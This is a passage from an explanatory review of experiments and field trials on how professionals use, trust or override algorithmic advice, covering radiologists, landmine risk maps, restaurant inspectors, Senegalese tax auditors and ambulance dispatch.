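It is natural to expect experienced staff to catch the errors that novices miss. The pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire were professionals, however, and Mosier argues that experience can work against a pilot by leading him to see what he expects to see. The Greek teachers had taught for about 20 years on average, and Goulas and colleagues found that the effect of the label didn't vary significantly with experience. (They describe their study as the first experimental evidence on whether experts can correct algorithmic input, which overlooks the pilots of the 1990s.)

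Among the teachers who saw a harsh mark, the label clearly affected those under 51, those with a master's degree or doctorate, those in the humanities and those who rated themselves highly on technology. It had little or no detectable effect on the other groups. The technology result is some evidence against the idea that people who know computers well will supervise them well. But some of the groups' confidence intervals overlap, including those for age, so it would be unwise to choose reviewers by these traits.

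The marking task was also an odd test of expertise, since anyone who could count to five could find the fair mark. It tested whether teachers would overrule a mark they could easily see was wrong. A harder test would include an error that takes training to notice, such as a wiring fault in a photograph that an electrician would spot and a new inspector would miss. Experience might help a great deal with such errors, but the teachers' results can't show whether it does.

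The radiologists did have to use their training. Before they started, Agarwal and colleagues told them how the model had performed against other radiologists, showed them 50 example cases with its predictions and made them pass a quiz. One question checked that they knew the model used only the X-ray. They still did worse when its prediction was uncertain, but having the clinical history to interpret helped them. Expertise seems more useful for drawing on information the computer lacks than for resisting its suggestions, though this comparison is indirect because the study had no untrained group.

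Some of experience's apparent protection against bad advice may come from how people measure it. Working alone, a trainee might get 60 of 100 cases right and an expert 90. If both receive wrong advice on every case and abandon half of their right answers, the trainee finishes with 30 right and the expert with 45. The expert's higher score makes experience look protective, but both have a relative self-reliance of 50%, and the expert has lost 45 right answers while the trainee has lost 30. It can make sense to give the expert the harder cases, but that doesn't mean she needs less protection from a faulty list.

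### From one planted error to a list

Every mark that the teachers saw was wrong, which isn't true of any list a department would keep. How often advice is wrong determines whether it does more good than harm:

change in accuracy = (share of advice that is right × gain when right) − (share that is wrong × loss when wrong)

Suppose correct advice raises accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 30. If an experimenter plants errors in half the cases, the advice will lower accuracy by 10 points overall. If she plants them in a tenth of the cases, it will raise accuracy by 6 points. The advice has no overall effect when a quarter of it is wrong. Such an experiment can measure the gain and the loss, but the overall result depends on the error rate the experimenter chose. To estimate the effect in its own work, a department needs to use the error rate of its own system.

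Even that calculation assumes that people react to a wrong recommendation the same way however often they see one, which is probably untrue. Someone who catches several errors in an hour has reason to start checking everything, whereas an inspector has little reason to keep checking a list that has been reliable for two years. Experiments with many planted errors may therefore understate how readily staff would follow a rare one. The teachers had no chance to learn to trust the advice more or less, because each saw only one mark.

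The stakes were also low. Goulas and colleagues gave 50 cents to charity for each completed survey, however well the teacher had marked, and no pupil's grade depended on the result. Low stakes might explain some carelessness, but when Agarwal and colleagues offered a random subset of their radiologists the chance of a $120 bonus for accurate estimates, it had no significant effect. A bonus also doesn't reproduce the risk of blame. Participants don't have to explain to an inquiry why they followed a bad recommendation, or to a manager why they overrode a good one. Experiments like these are therefore weak evidence about staff who follow or override the list to protect themselves.

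Workload is another difference. The radiologists, for instance, had no explicit time limit. Mosier describes a study in which pilots had to diagnose a problem from several indicators. When the indicators conflicted, pilots took longer and checked more of them. Under time pressure they searched less thoroughly and missed relevant information, and conflicting indicators made this effect worse. An inspector with a full schedule and a letter that contradicts the list is in much the same position, so results from unhurried participants may be too favourable.

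These experiments differ from a priority list mainly because the participants already had each case in front of them and could correct it without giving up another. The omission errors in the flight simulators come closest, because the pilots had to notice something the automation hadn't alerted them to. But the pilots could see their instruments, whereas the inspector would have to open one of 900 files that nobody has asked her to read.

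An experimenter could test a list using the hypothetical department's numbers, giving one group of inspectors 1,000 invented files, a ranking and a budget of 100 visits, and a second group the same files in random order. She would place tenants' letters in the files of ten hazardous sites ranked far below the cut-off, then record which files people opened, which sites they added to or dropped from the schedule, and how many hazardous sites their final schedules contained. She would also need to put letters in the files of some clean sites, because otherwise an inspector who acted on every letter would appear to judge perfectly when to override the ranking.

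## How the screen presents a risk score, and what changes when it is varied

Two departments could use the same model but give their inspectors very different screens. Suppose the model gives the site ranked 100th an 8.1% chance of being hazardous and the site ranked 101st a 7.9% chance. A numbered list would show the two sites next to each other, and a column of probabilities would show that their risks are almost equal. But if the designer sorts sites into categories and starts "high risk" at 8%, the first site gets the same label as a site with a 90% chance, while the second gets a lower one. A map based on those categories might show the first site in red and the second in yellow.

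An inspector can't judge from ranks alone whether swapping one site for another is worthwhile, since the difference in risk between neighbours on the list might be a fifth of a percentage point or twenty points. Probabilities show that difference, provided they are calibrated, which means that about 8 in every 100 sites given an 8% chance of being hazardous turn out to be so.

The designer also decides what to show below the capacity cut-off. If the screen stops at the top 100, an inspector with a tenant's letter about a building can't tell whether it ranked 101st or 990th. Some sites rank low because their records are clean, and others because the department has hardly any records on them. Unless the screen marks missing data, the inspector can't distinguish these sites. The designer can add the model's reasons or its confidence, as in the marker that dispatchers saw in a Swedish trial.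 The score can appear at once or only after the inspector has recorded her own view. The form's starting state may also matter, because if the schedule opens with the top 100 sites already filled in, following the list takes no clicks and every swap takes several.

### A red cell for a small risk

Colour can make a risk look larger than it is. According to Liu and colleagues, over 60% of Americans live in places where judges can consult a risk assessment tool when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. These tools estimate how likely the defendant is to miss the court date or commit a new crime. One of them came with a decision matrix, a grid that turned scores into a recommendation. The matrix once used red for emphasis, although the absolute risk was low.

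Suppose that 2% of defendants in a tool's lowest category and 8% in its highest would commit a violent crime before trial. The highest category is four times as risky, and a scale from green to red conveys that well. But 92 out of 100 defendants in the red category would commit no such crime, and a judge who reads red as "dangerous" might detain them all. This is less of a problem for a fire inspector with 100 visits to make, who can choose them reasonably well from the order alone. A judge has no quota to fill, so she needs to know how large the risk is.

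Detention figures can't show whether the red made a difference. Pretrial detention fell by 67% after New Jersey introduced an assessment tool, for example, but Liu and colleagues warn that jurisdictions often introduce such tools alongside other reforms. An experiment would need to show judges the same scores with and without the colour to isolate its effect.

### A landmine map, step by step

In *RELand*, Dulce Rubio, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe a risk map for mine clearance in Colombia, which they developed with the United Nations Mine Action Service and a Colombian clearance organisation. The map supports the first stage, in which experts use records and interviews with residents to decide where mines may be. Other teams then check those areas with detectors or animals and clear the ones where they confirm a hazard.

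The system divides a municipality into squares of 500 by 500 metres. For each square, a model combines 70 pieces of information, such as the distance to past landmine incidents, the distance to coca fields and whether people graze livestock there. The model was trained on data from 15 municipalities that had already gone through clearance, where only 1.6% of the squares had contained mines or confirmed hazards.

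A planner opens a web map, searches for her area and can view three layers. The first shows recorded landmine incidents. A blank square on this layer may mean that there are no mines or that nobody has found them yet. The developers avoided this ambiguity by training the model only on municipalities that teams had thoroughly inspected, but the planner still faces it in a new area.

The second layer colours each square by its predicted risk. The developers think the map is easier for experts to read because the model's scores spread out between 0 and 1. But that spread may also lead planners to mistake a high score for a high chance of mines, as with the red cell in the pretrial matrix. The four measures the developers use to judge the model depend only on the order of the squares, so they can't show that squares with a score of 0.8 contain mines 80% of the time.

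The third layer marks zones of low, medium and high risk. A statistical test identifies groups of neighbouring squares whose scores are more alike than chance would explain, at the 1% significance level. The test uses only the model's own scores, so it would find significant clusters even if the model were wrong about the whole valley. A planner might misread "statistically significant" as meaning that those squares almost certainly contain mines.

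A later version also chooses areas to fit a budget. Dulce Rubio (2024), in *Identification of hazardous areas for priority landmine clearance*, explains that simply taking the highest-scoring squares would scatter the teams and their equipment across the region. The new method therefore gives extra credit for choosing squares close together. If r is a square's score and d the distance between two squares, the value of choosing a pair is

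value = r₁ + r₂ + 2 × √(r₁ × r₂) × e^(−λd)

where λ sets how quickly the bonus fades with distance. Suppose there is money for two squares. Square A scores 0.50 but is far from anything else, while B (0.45) and C (0.40) are neighbours, close enough for the last factor to be 0.9. Choosing A and B is worth 0.95, because the bonus is practically zero. Choosing B and C is worth 0.85 + 0.76 = 1.61. The system leaves out A, the riskiest of the three.

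That may well be the right plan, since moving a clearance team is expensive. But a planner who sees only the selected areas could conclude that A is fairly safe. And if she puts A back because a farmer has warned her, the records will show an override, even though she and the model both rate A the most dangerous square.

Most of the published testing concerns the model. In simulations on Colombian data, it ranked an average of 132 mine-free squares above each mined one. Ranking only by distance to past incidents, which is roughly how planners work now, placed an average of 227 above it. The team also discussed the maps with field staff and local communities. Residents of one municipality asked for priority in two areas that the model had also marked, and Dulce Rubio and colleagues report that the risk map broadly matched what experts expected. By November 2024, clearance teams had found three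 landmines in one of the prioritised areas. Folts reports in *Dulce Rubio Develops Tool to Address Landmines* that the field test had run for more than a year in two municipalities. Neither the 2023 paper nor Dulce Rubio's later account compares plans staff made with the map to plans made without it.

Agreement between the map and the experts is weak evidence that the map helps, since the experts might have picked the same areas without it, or agreed only because they had seen it first. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Offer Humanitarian Mine Action?*, Gasser (2024) asks readers whether they would walk on land that an unproven technology had declared safe, and worries about systems for locating hazards that get only one or two trials. RELand's developers say that it should never be used to declare land safe and that experts should always weigh its predictions against other information,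 but they haven't tested whether the three layers help experts do this.

### Judging before or after seeing the score

The display choice with the most direct evidence from professionals is whether experts see the advice before forming a view. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked them which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight had to record a diagnosis first, and could then see the AI's assessment and revise. The screen showed the AI's confidence in each finding and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle.

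| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that the radiologist reported | 71% | 65% |
| Reported, when AI confidence was 60–65% (flagged) | 48% | 40% |
| Reported, when AI confidence was 55–59% (not flagged) | 20% | 25% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right, clearer findings only | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, clearer findings only | 62% | 66% |
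| Images on which the radiologist called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The second and third rows are the most relevant to choosing a cut-off for a list. Findings just above the 60% threshold carry a red triangle but otherwise differ very little from those just below it. Among radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start, the share reporting the finding rose by 28 percentage points across the threshold. It rose by 15 points in the other group, but the triangle can explain little of that, because these radiologists had made their diagnoses before seeing it and hardly ever changed them. That leaves about 13 points as the effect of the triangle. Fogliato and colleagues' own estimate, which adjusts for the AI's exact confidence, gives the same difference (24 points against 11). If inspectors respond in the same way to a cut-off after the 100th site, they will treat the 100th and 101st sites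 as much more different than their scores are.

The flag's influence depended on how serious the finding was. For findings that would need urgent treatment, the two groups reported nearly equal shares of those the AI had flagged (67% and 65%). For less serious findings, the shares were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have looked more carefully when a mistake would matter more.

Seeing the AI's output immediately made the radiologists slightly more accurate when it was right and slightly less accurate when it was wrong. For the clearer findings, the gain was 2 points and the loss was 4, so showing the output immediately would improve overall accuracy on them as long as the AI was wrong less than a third of the time. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Across all the findings, the two groups' accuracy was 91% and 90%, while the AI alone scored 94%.

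Recording a diagnosis first protected the radiologists from bad advice mainly by making them ignore almost all advice, good or bad. They changed 70 of their 10,560 first diagnoses, and when they disagreed with the AI they deferred to it only about 5% of the time, although it was more accurate than they were. The other group seems to have taken disagreement more seriously. They said they would ask a colleague in 22% of cases where they saw an urgent finding that the AI hadn't flagged, compared with 9% in the group that diagnosed first.

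Many experiments measure reliance by asking people for their own judgement first. If being asked makes people stick to their answers, these experiments will understate how far staff defer when they see the list first.

Experiments with lay people have had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen in which judging first made predictions slightly more accurate, an earlier one of their own in which the order made no detectable difference, and one by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which judging first reduced reliance on wrong advice. Their later experiment has the advantage of testing professionals on their usual kind of task, but it included only 19, all from one company. The participants saw a single image of each dog and no case notes, so they had little information of their own with which to contradict the AI.

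Judging first is also much harder to arrange with a ranking. The radiologist was going to look at the X-ray anyway, but an inspector who had to judge all 1,000 sites before seeing the list would need 333 hours, at 20 minutes a file. The department adopted the list because it didn't have that time.

### Prompts that make people think

Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the advice is one of several techniques that researchers call cognitive forcing, because they interrupt the habit of accepting whatever is on the screen. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants chose which ingredient of a meal to replace in order to cut its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some decided first and could revise their choice after seeing the advice, some had to wait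 for the advice to appear, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants got the advice and an explanation straight away.

People in the forcing groups accepted wrong advice less often than those who were just given the advice with an explanation, but they still accepted a good deal of it. The more a design reduced over-reliance, the less people tended to like it. The designs helped people more if they said they enjoyed effortful thinking, so a department might find that the prompts help least with the staff who most need them. Fogliato and colleagues, summarising this research, add that such designs can take extra time and make people less willing to work with an AI.

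The radiologists also disliked having to diagnose first, even though it did not slow them down. Both groups took about 190 seconds per image on average. But when asked to rate, from 1 to 7, how much the AI had sped up their work, those who had to diagnose first gave it 2.5 and the others 4.2, presumably because the first group had to go back over work they had already finished. A manager who relied on staff feedback would probably remove the prompt for being slow, but removing it would not save time.

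A department could limit the annoyance by interrupting people only on certain cases. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists for a written reason when they disagree with a very confident AI about a serious finding. Overriding the AI would then take more work than following it, which would discourage both right and wrong overrides. To encourage checking without favouring the AI, the prompt would also have to appear sometimes when the radiologist agrees.

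### Explanations help when they make checking cheaper

Designers often show the reasons for a recommendation in the hope that people will spot a bad one. On the cost-benefit account of checking, this should work only if the explanation makes errors quicker or easier to find. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five experiments with 731 lay participants, who solved mazes with a simulated AI's help. When a maze was easy, an explanation made little difference because people could check the answer well enough without it. When it was hard, showing the AI's proposed path reduced over-reliance, because following a line to see whether it runs into a wall is much easier than solving the maze. The benefit shrank when the explanation was hard to follow. People also over-relied less when they stood to earn more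 by being right.

In a randomised experiment reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with explanations. A model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. When the biased model came with explanations, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, but the difference of about 2 points could easily be due to chance.

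The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the model. An alert clinician could have guessed that something was wrong if the bright patch was somewhere irrelevant, but she would have needed to know what a heat map from a sound model looks like, and she still had to make the diagnosis herself. Anyone can test a path through a maze, whereas a heat map is only a clue about where the model's answer came from. This difference would make the two results consistent, but the experiments differed in so many other ways, including who took part, that they can't prove this explanation.

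More recent work hasn't overturned the clinicians' result. In the 2026 experiment *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations also failed to help people reject wrong advice. To find out which part of a display matters, experimenters need to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the reasons, which they can't do by comparing only "AI with explanations" and "no AI". *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) has more suitable comparison groups. Some participants received no support, some saw only the AI's label, and others had a fuller display that they either could or couldn't interact with.

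RELand's explanations serve a different need. The clearance organisations asked for them because they have to tell communities why their land is or isn't a priority. The system provides a table showing how much each kind of information matters to the model overall. Mines recorded within half a kilometre matter a lot, and rainfall very little. This may help at a public meeting, but it doesn't show why a particular square scored high, so it gives a planner almost nothing to check.

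For the invented department, a more useful explanation might be "two blocked exits, inspection of 3 March, page 4". When 1% of the low-ranked sites are hazardous, reading a whole file takes 20 minutes but has an expected benefit of only 12 minutes. If a pointer like this let an inspector check the main facts in 5 minutes, the check would be worth making even if it revealed only half as many hazards, since the expected benefit would be 6 minutes. However, it would lead her only to evidence the model had used, which wouldn't include the tenant's letter. The designer could easily add a note that the score doesn't account for complaints, so the inspector would know that the letter is new information.

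### What nobody has tried on a ranking

All of these experiments were short, whereas an inspector may use the same screen every day for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to it. The veterinary radiologists showed some change even within 40 images. The difference between the two groups in how often they called the AI useful was less than 10 percentage points on the first five images and as much as 30 on the last five. Staff who tolerate a prompt in a one-hour experiment could be clicking through it without reading by the second month.

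Wang and Baiocchi also point out that when a trial finds no overall effect, the tool may be delivering useful help badly. The obvious way to check is to vary the display, but doing so case by case can bias the comparison. If an inspector sees red flags on Monday's sites and none on Tuesday's, the habits she forms on Monday will affect what she does on Tuesday.

The larger gap is that none of these experiments gave experts a fixed number of visits and then varied whether sites appeared as ranks, probabilities or colours, where the cutoff fell, or whether sites below it were visible. RELand's map has most of these features, but its developers did not test any of them on planners.

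Results from single cases may not carry over to a list. Suppose a prompt makes the invented department's inspector look harder at her 100 listed sites, and she rightly drops 10 clean ones. In a single-case experiment, that would count as ten corrected errors, but on a list it only frees ten visits. If she fills those visits with random sites from the 900 below the cutoff, of which 3.3% are hazardous, she will find about 0.3 extra hazards on average. To do better, she would need help choosing among those 900 sites, which many screens don't show.

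## Trials in which inspectors and tax auditors were handed a list

Two field trials tested what staff do with a whole list of cases when algorithms have selected some of them. In an American city, restaurant inspectors received lists that mixed their own choices with those of two algorithms. In Senegal, tax inspectors chose about half of the year's audits, and most of the rest came from a risk score. Staff in both places skipped the algorithmic cases more often than their own. The restaurant inspectors probably missed violations as a result, but in Senegal the inspectors found more evasion in the cases they had chosen themselves than in those from the risk score.

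### A mixed list for restaurant inspectors

*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a pilot that a large city's inspections department ran in February and March 2016. Most of the detailed figures come from a preliminary draft of the same title by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues. The department had 20 to 30 inspectors, who had to visit every establishment in their wards at least twice a year but reached only 40% of them.

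Before each two-week period, the head inspector asked each inspector to rank the restaurants she intended to visit next, usually 15 to 21. The city's data team added an equal number from the top of each of two algorithms' rankings, removed duplicates and shuffled the list. The simple algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The complex one was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It used past inspections, Yelp reviews and other Yelp data, and had been one of the winners of an open contest. The department asked inspectors to work down the shuffled list.

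Each inspector had already named her own choices, so the researchers knew roughly what she would have done without the algorithms, which a service's records seldom show. Because the list was shuffled, an inspector who worked down it would also visit about the same share of each group.

Inspectors visited 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists. The main analysis covers the 674 restaurants that an inspector or an algorithm had ranked in the top 20, and inspectors visited 280 of these. The department gave 1 point for a minor violation, 2 for a critical one and 5 for one that posed a risk of food-borne illness.

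| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share visited | Average points at those visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Complex algorithm only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| More than one of the three | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

Restaurants ranked highly only by an algorithm averaged about 5 points (over 70%) more than those ranked highly only by an inspector, a difference equivalent to one extra violation of the most serious kind. Across all 361 visits the difference was about 55%, which Glaeser and colleagues summarise as a gain of more than 50%. Yet inspectors were only half as likely to visit the restaurants chosen only by an algorithm as the ones they alone had chosen, and nearly every inspector favoured their own choices.

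The complex algorithm's choices averaged 0.15 points more than the simple one's. The confidence interval runs from 3.8 points in the simple algorithm's favour to 4.1 in the complex one's, so the trial was too small to settle whether complexity helps. The trial does suggest that a department could improve on its inspectors' choices using only data from its own past inspections.

If inspectors had visited every group at the same rate, their visits would have averaged 10.3 points instead of 9.2, or 12% more, assuming the unvisited restaurants were like the visited ones. The loss is this small because so many restaurants on the lists were the inspectors' own choices.

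The lists probably still did some good. Of the inspectors' 280 visits, 78 were to restaurants that only the algorithms had ranked in the top 20, and inspectors found an average of 12.6 points there. Kim and colleagues write in one summary that the gains in prediction "did not result in improved decisions", and in another that they "do not fully translate" into better decisions. The weaker wording fits these numbers better. But no group of inspectors worked without the lists, so the trial can't measure any improvement.

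### Whether the overrides served another purpose

An override that finds fewer violations could still be sensible if it saves travel or gets an inspector to a long-overdue restaurant. When city staff asked inspectors why they had departed from the list, they most often said that it didn't account for distance. Glaeser and colleagues compared how far each inspector travelled to her next restaurant with the distance to the nearest algorithm-ranked one she hadn't visited, and found that the algorithm-ranked one was often closer.

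Inspectors also weren't clearly catching up on late visits. Restaurants that only inspectors had ranked had gone an average of 181 days without an inspection, compared with 165 for the simple algorithm's choices and 153 for the complex one's, and chance could explain the differences. Inspectors weren't concentrating on more serious violations either, since the algorithms' choices had slightly more violations at every level of severity. The number of Yelp reviews, a rough guide to how many people eat at a restaurant, didn't differ significantly. In the published article, Kim and colleagues accept that inspectors were partly pursuing other aims, but still find that they didn't do substantially better on those aims.

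Inspectors may have trusted their own rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot reported that inspectors expected more violations at chains, seafood restaurants, and older or cheaper places. The restaurants that only inspectors ranked had been open for an average of 7.3 years, compared with 3.2 for the simple algorithm's choices and 1.7 for the complex one's. Most of the other differences were small, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, inspectors overrode the lists because of beliefs that predicted violations less well than a simple average of past violations.

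The pilot provides little evidence about algorithm aversion, because the department never told inspectors that an algorithm was involved. It told them only that the data team had used data to add restaurants that were more likely to have violations. Some inspectors may have guessed that an algorithm was used, but the trial didn't test whether knowing would have made them follow the list more or less. It also had no group that received a colleague's choices, as some of the Greek teachers did, so the inspectors may have been reluctant to follow anyone's plan but their own.

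An inspector could also tell which restaurants on the list she hadn't chosen herself. She knew the data team considered them risky and may have inspected them more strictly, as Kannan and colleagues feared might happen in Chicago. That would exaggerate the algorithms' advantage.

### What other departments do with their lists

To find out whether the pilot city was unusual, the researchers interviewed officials in other large American cities. The draft covers 29 departments and the published article 55, and all of them gave inspectors considerable freedom in choosing where to go. In the draft, 76% of departments were behind on their inspections, and over 70% rated the importance of inspectors' discretion 4 or 5 out of 5. Seven used some kind of algorithm. Every department that had tried a more sophisticated one had gone back to something simpler. Most of the departments without an algorithm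 thought they lacked the data or the technical skill, although all of them had records of past inspections.

One manager gave the example of restaurants near a baseball stadium, which get busier and may neglect hygiene once the season starts. An inspector would know this, but a model might not account for it. This isn't a strong argument for leaving the choice to inspectors, because the data team could add the game schedule to the model. Managers also said inspectors should group their visits by area, and two departments valued discretion because it helps prevent burnout.

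One department offered its 36 inspectors algorithmic recommendations, but 39% never used them and only four inspectors used them every week. Yet in the department's survey, 47% of inspectors called the tool useful or extremely useful, and only 6% said it wasn't useful. Many of these inspectors approved of a tool they seldom used, unlike the Greek teachers, who followed AI despite distrusting it.

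The pilot city kept experimenting with targeting for a few years, then went back to scheduling inspections based on complaints and the number required.

### Half of Senegal's tax audits

Until 2018, tax inspectors in Senegal chose every audit themselves, as Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022) explain in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?*. The researchers then worked with the tax administration to let a risk score choose about half of the audits in the participating tax centres. Some were full audits, in which a team visits the firm and may keep requesting information for up to a year. Others were desk audits, in which one inspector examines a firm's tax returns from the office.

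The score uses two kinds of warning sign. A discrepancy is a mismatch between a firm's declarations and third-party records, such as declared sales lower than those in the records. An anomaly is a figure out of line with firms of similar size in the same sector, such as an unusually low profit rate. The researchers combined these signs with a fixed formula that inspectors could understand, then ranked firms within comparable groups. They avoided machine learning partly because the administration had few past audit results to train a model on.

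Inspectors proposed their own cases before they knew which ones had been selected by score. Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2018) registered the trial as *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* and planned 317 full audits. Of these, 166 were selected by the tax authority and 167 by score, with 16 selected by both. For desk audits, the 2022 paper describes each inspector's cases as 45% her own choices, 45% selected by score and 10% random. The registered plan had a larger random share, at 202 of 798.

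Only about one in ten of the full audits on either list was also on the other, so the inspectors' list and the score-based list contained mostly different firms. The small overlap doesn't show which list was better. In the slides for *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, Bachas (2018) says that discretion lets inspectors use their private information about firms but risks misjudgement, bias and corruption.

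The researchers also varied the information that inspectors received for desk audits, regardless of how the firm was chosen. For some firms, inspectors received nothing extra, while for others they received the three most important warning signs, either alone or with a spreadsheet of the firm's tax declarations and third-party reports for the past four years. In the 2022 results, the extra information made inspectors more likely to start audits but didn't significantly increase the amount audits recovered. This fits the explanation based on the effort of checking, since the spreadsheet saved inspectors the work of collecting the data.

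### The results and their revision

The newest version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that audits selected by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those selected by inspectors, and detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption, although reducing corruption is one of the usual reasons for limiting inspectors' discretion.

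An earlier abstract by Bachas and colleagues gave figures of 18 points and 89%, which also appear in the listing for the version issued through the Centre for Economic Policy Research. Neither the new abstract nor the published code and documentation explains the change. *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) reports that a World Bank team reran the code and obtained the same results. This is reassuring about the calculations, but it doesn't show that the newer method is better than the one that produced 89%.

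The findings had also changed between earlier versions. In the 2022 version, inspectors were only 4 percentage points less likely to start audits selected by the score, and the payments they demanded were statistically equivalent for the two methods. In a 2024 seminar abstract, Brockmeyer still reported that both methods detected similar amounts of evasion, and that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed less staff time. In both 2025 versions, the inspectors' selections performed better, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

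Some of the gap may come from audits that never took place. If the 47% counts each of these as finding nothing, then:

evasion found per planned audit = share of audits conducted × evasion found per conducted audit

Suppose inspectors conducted 60% of the audits they selected themselves and 43% of those selected by the score. Even if every conducted audit found the same amount, the score's half of the programme would find 28% less. For the total shortfall to be 47%, each audit conducted in that half would also have to find 26% less. Only that 26% could be due to which firms the score selected, and some of it might be due to how hard inspectors worked on them.

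### Why the verdicts differ

Inspectors in the American city probably under-relied on the algorithm when they skipped its cases, while tax auditors in Senegal often made a good decision by doing so. One reason is that the restaurant algorithms had better data. The contest that produced the complex algorithm used more than 30,000 past inspections from about nine years, and each recorded the outcome the algorithms had to predict.

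The Senegalese score was not trained on audit results. Its discrepancy indicators required third-party data, which existed for only about 28% of taxpayers. In the 2022 results, audits selected by the score were more likely than those selected by inspectors to uncover evasion at firms with such data, and less likely at firms without it. Bachas and colleagues estimate that even machine learning would have increased the evasion detected only moderately, so a better model might not have closed the gap.

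The score was also poorly designed for finding large sums. It compared each firm with others of its size, whereas inspectors tended to avoid firms with low turnover, and the firms they chose reported revenues 50–80% larger than those selected by the score. A small firm that hides 10 million francs of tax may look more suspicious than a large one that hides 20 million, because the sum is a bigger share of its turnover, but auditing the large firm would recover more. Some of the inspectors' advantage may therefore come from pursuing larger sums, and the researchers could have added firm size to the formula without any private information.

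Tax audits are also more complex than restaurant inspections. A trained inspector can see that a refrigerator isn't cold enough, but an auditor has to work out what a firm really earned, then defend her findings when the firm replies and perhaps again on appeal. She may do well to choose firms whose evasion she knows how to prove, even if other firms evade more.

The choice of which firms to audit depends on who will do the audits, which a ranking of firms ignores. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) found evidence that this matters in a trial at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. When an algorithm drew up analysts' case lists in place of managers, the share of cases completed on time fell by 5 percentage points, because managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts. The Senegal trial may have had the same problem. Under the registered plan, the researchers assigned the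 desk audits chosen by the score to inspectors at random within each office, while inspectors would carry out the audits they had proposed themselves.

The restaurant inspectors probably had less private information. They moved to a new ward every two years and reached fewer than half of the establishments they were required to visit, so many restaurants on their lists must have been unfamiliar.

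### The cases that nobody completed

Staff decided which of the algorithm's cases to complete, and this could bias both comparisons. In the restaurant pilot, inspectors visited 57 of the 205 restaurants that only one algorithm had ranked in the top 20. Glaeser and colleagues found that inspectors hadn't chosen the restaurants nearest the top of the algorithms' rankings, but this check can't detect choices based on private information. Inspectors may have gone only to restaurants they already suspected and skipped the ones they knew to be clean.

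Inspectors visited 57 of the 205 restaurants the algorithms picked, and these averaged 11.8 points, compared with 6.8 for the restaurants inspectors chose themselves. For all 205 to average no more than 6.8, the 148 unvisited ones would have to average at most 4.9, less than half the average of those visited. Inspectors would have to be very good at spotting the algorithms' mistakes, yet their own choices suggest they were not especially good at predicting violations. A smaller bias is quite possible, and Glaeser and colleagues accept that the unvisited restaurants may have been much cleaner.

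In Senegal, skipped audits could have biased the results in either direction. If inspectors dropped the least promising cases on the score's list, the audits they conducted would make the list look better than it was. If they dropped the most difficult ones, they may have left some of the largest evasion undetected. Brockmeyer reported in 2024 that differences in the firms' recorded characteristics couldn't explain why inspectors conducted fewer of the score's audits.

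Even a completed audit may not be a fair test of the score. Bachas and colleagues note that inspectors could put less effort into the cases it selected, although their superiors pressed them to treat all cases equally. If an inspector searches a tax-evading firm half-heartedly and finds nothing, the records will wrongly suggest that the score picked a compliant firm. The random desk audits allow a fairer comparison, because inspectors hadn't chosen those firms either. If desk audits of firms selected by the score found more evasion than the random ones, the score would have some value, even if inspectors found still more in the cases they chose themselves.

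## Trials with dispatchers, child-protection workers and other case staff

In the restaurant and tax trials, nobody found out what the skipped cases would have revealed. This is much less of a problem in ambulance dispatch, because a patient who isn't sent the first ambulance usually gets a later one, whose crew also measures her vital signs. In child protection, hospital records show which children came to harm whether or not anyone investigated their families. Trials in these services can therefore check decisions about the cases that staff put last as well as the ones they put first.

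### One ambulance, two patients

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports MADLAD, a trial at two Swedish dispatch centres. The trial covered moments when an ambulance became free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. Nurses had already taken the calls and decided that these patients needed an ambulance, but not one with lights and sirens. A separate dispatcher then had to choose which of them would get the free ambulance.

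The dispatcher ticked the waiting patients on her screen and pressed a button. A model gave each patient a risk score based on 2,367 pieces of information, including age, the answers recorded during the call and words in the free-text notes. A server then randomly assigned that set of patients to one of two groups. In one group, a mark appeared beside the patient with the highest score, red if the model's confidence was high and orange if it was low. In the other, the server stored the scores without showing them to the dispatcher. Before sending the ambulance, the dispatcher in both groups talked to the nurses who had taken the calls.

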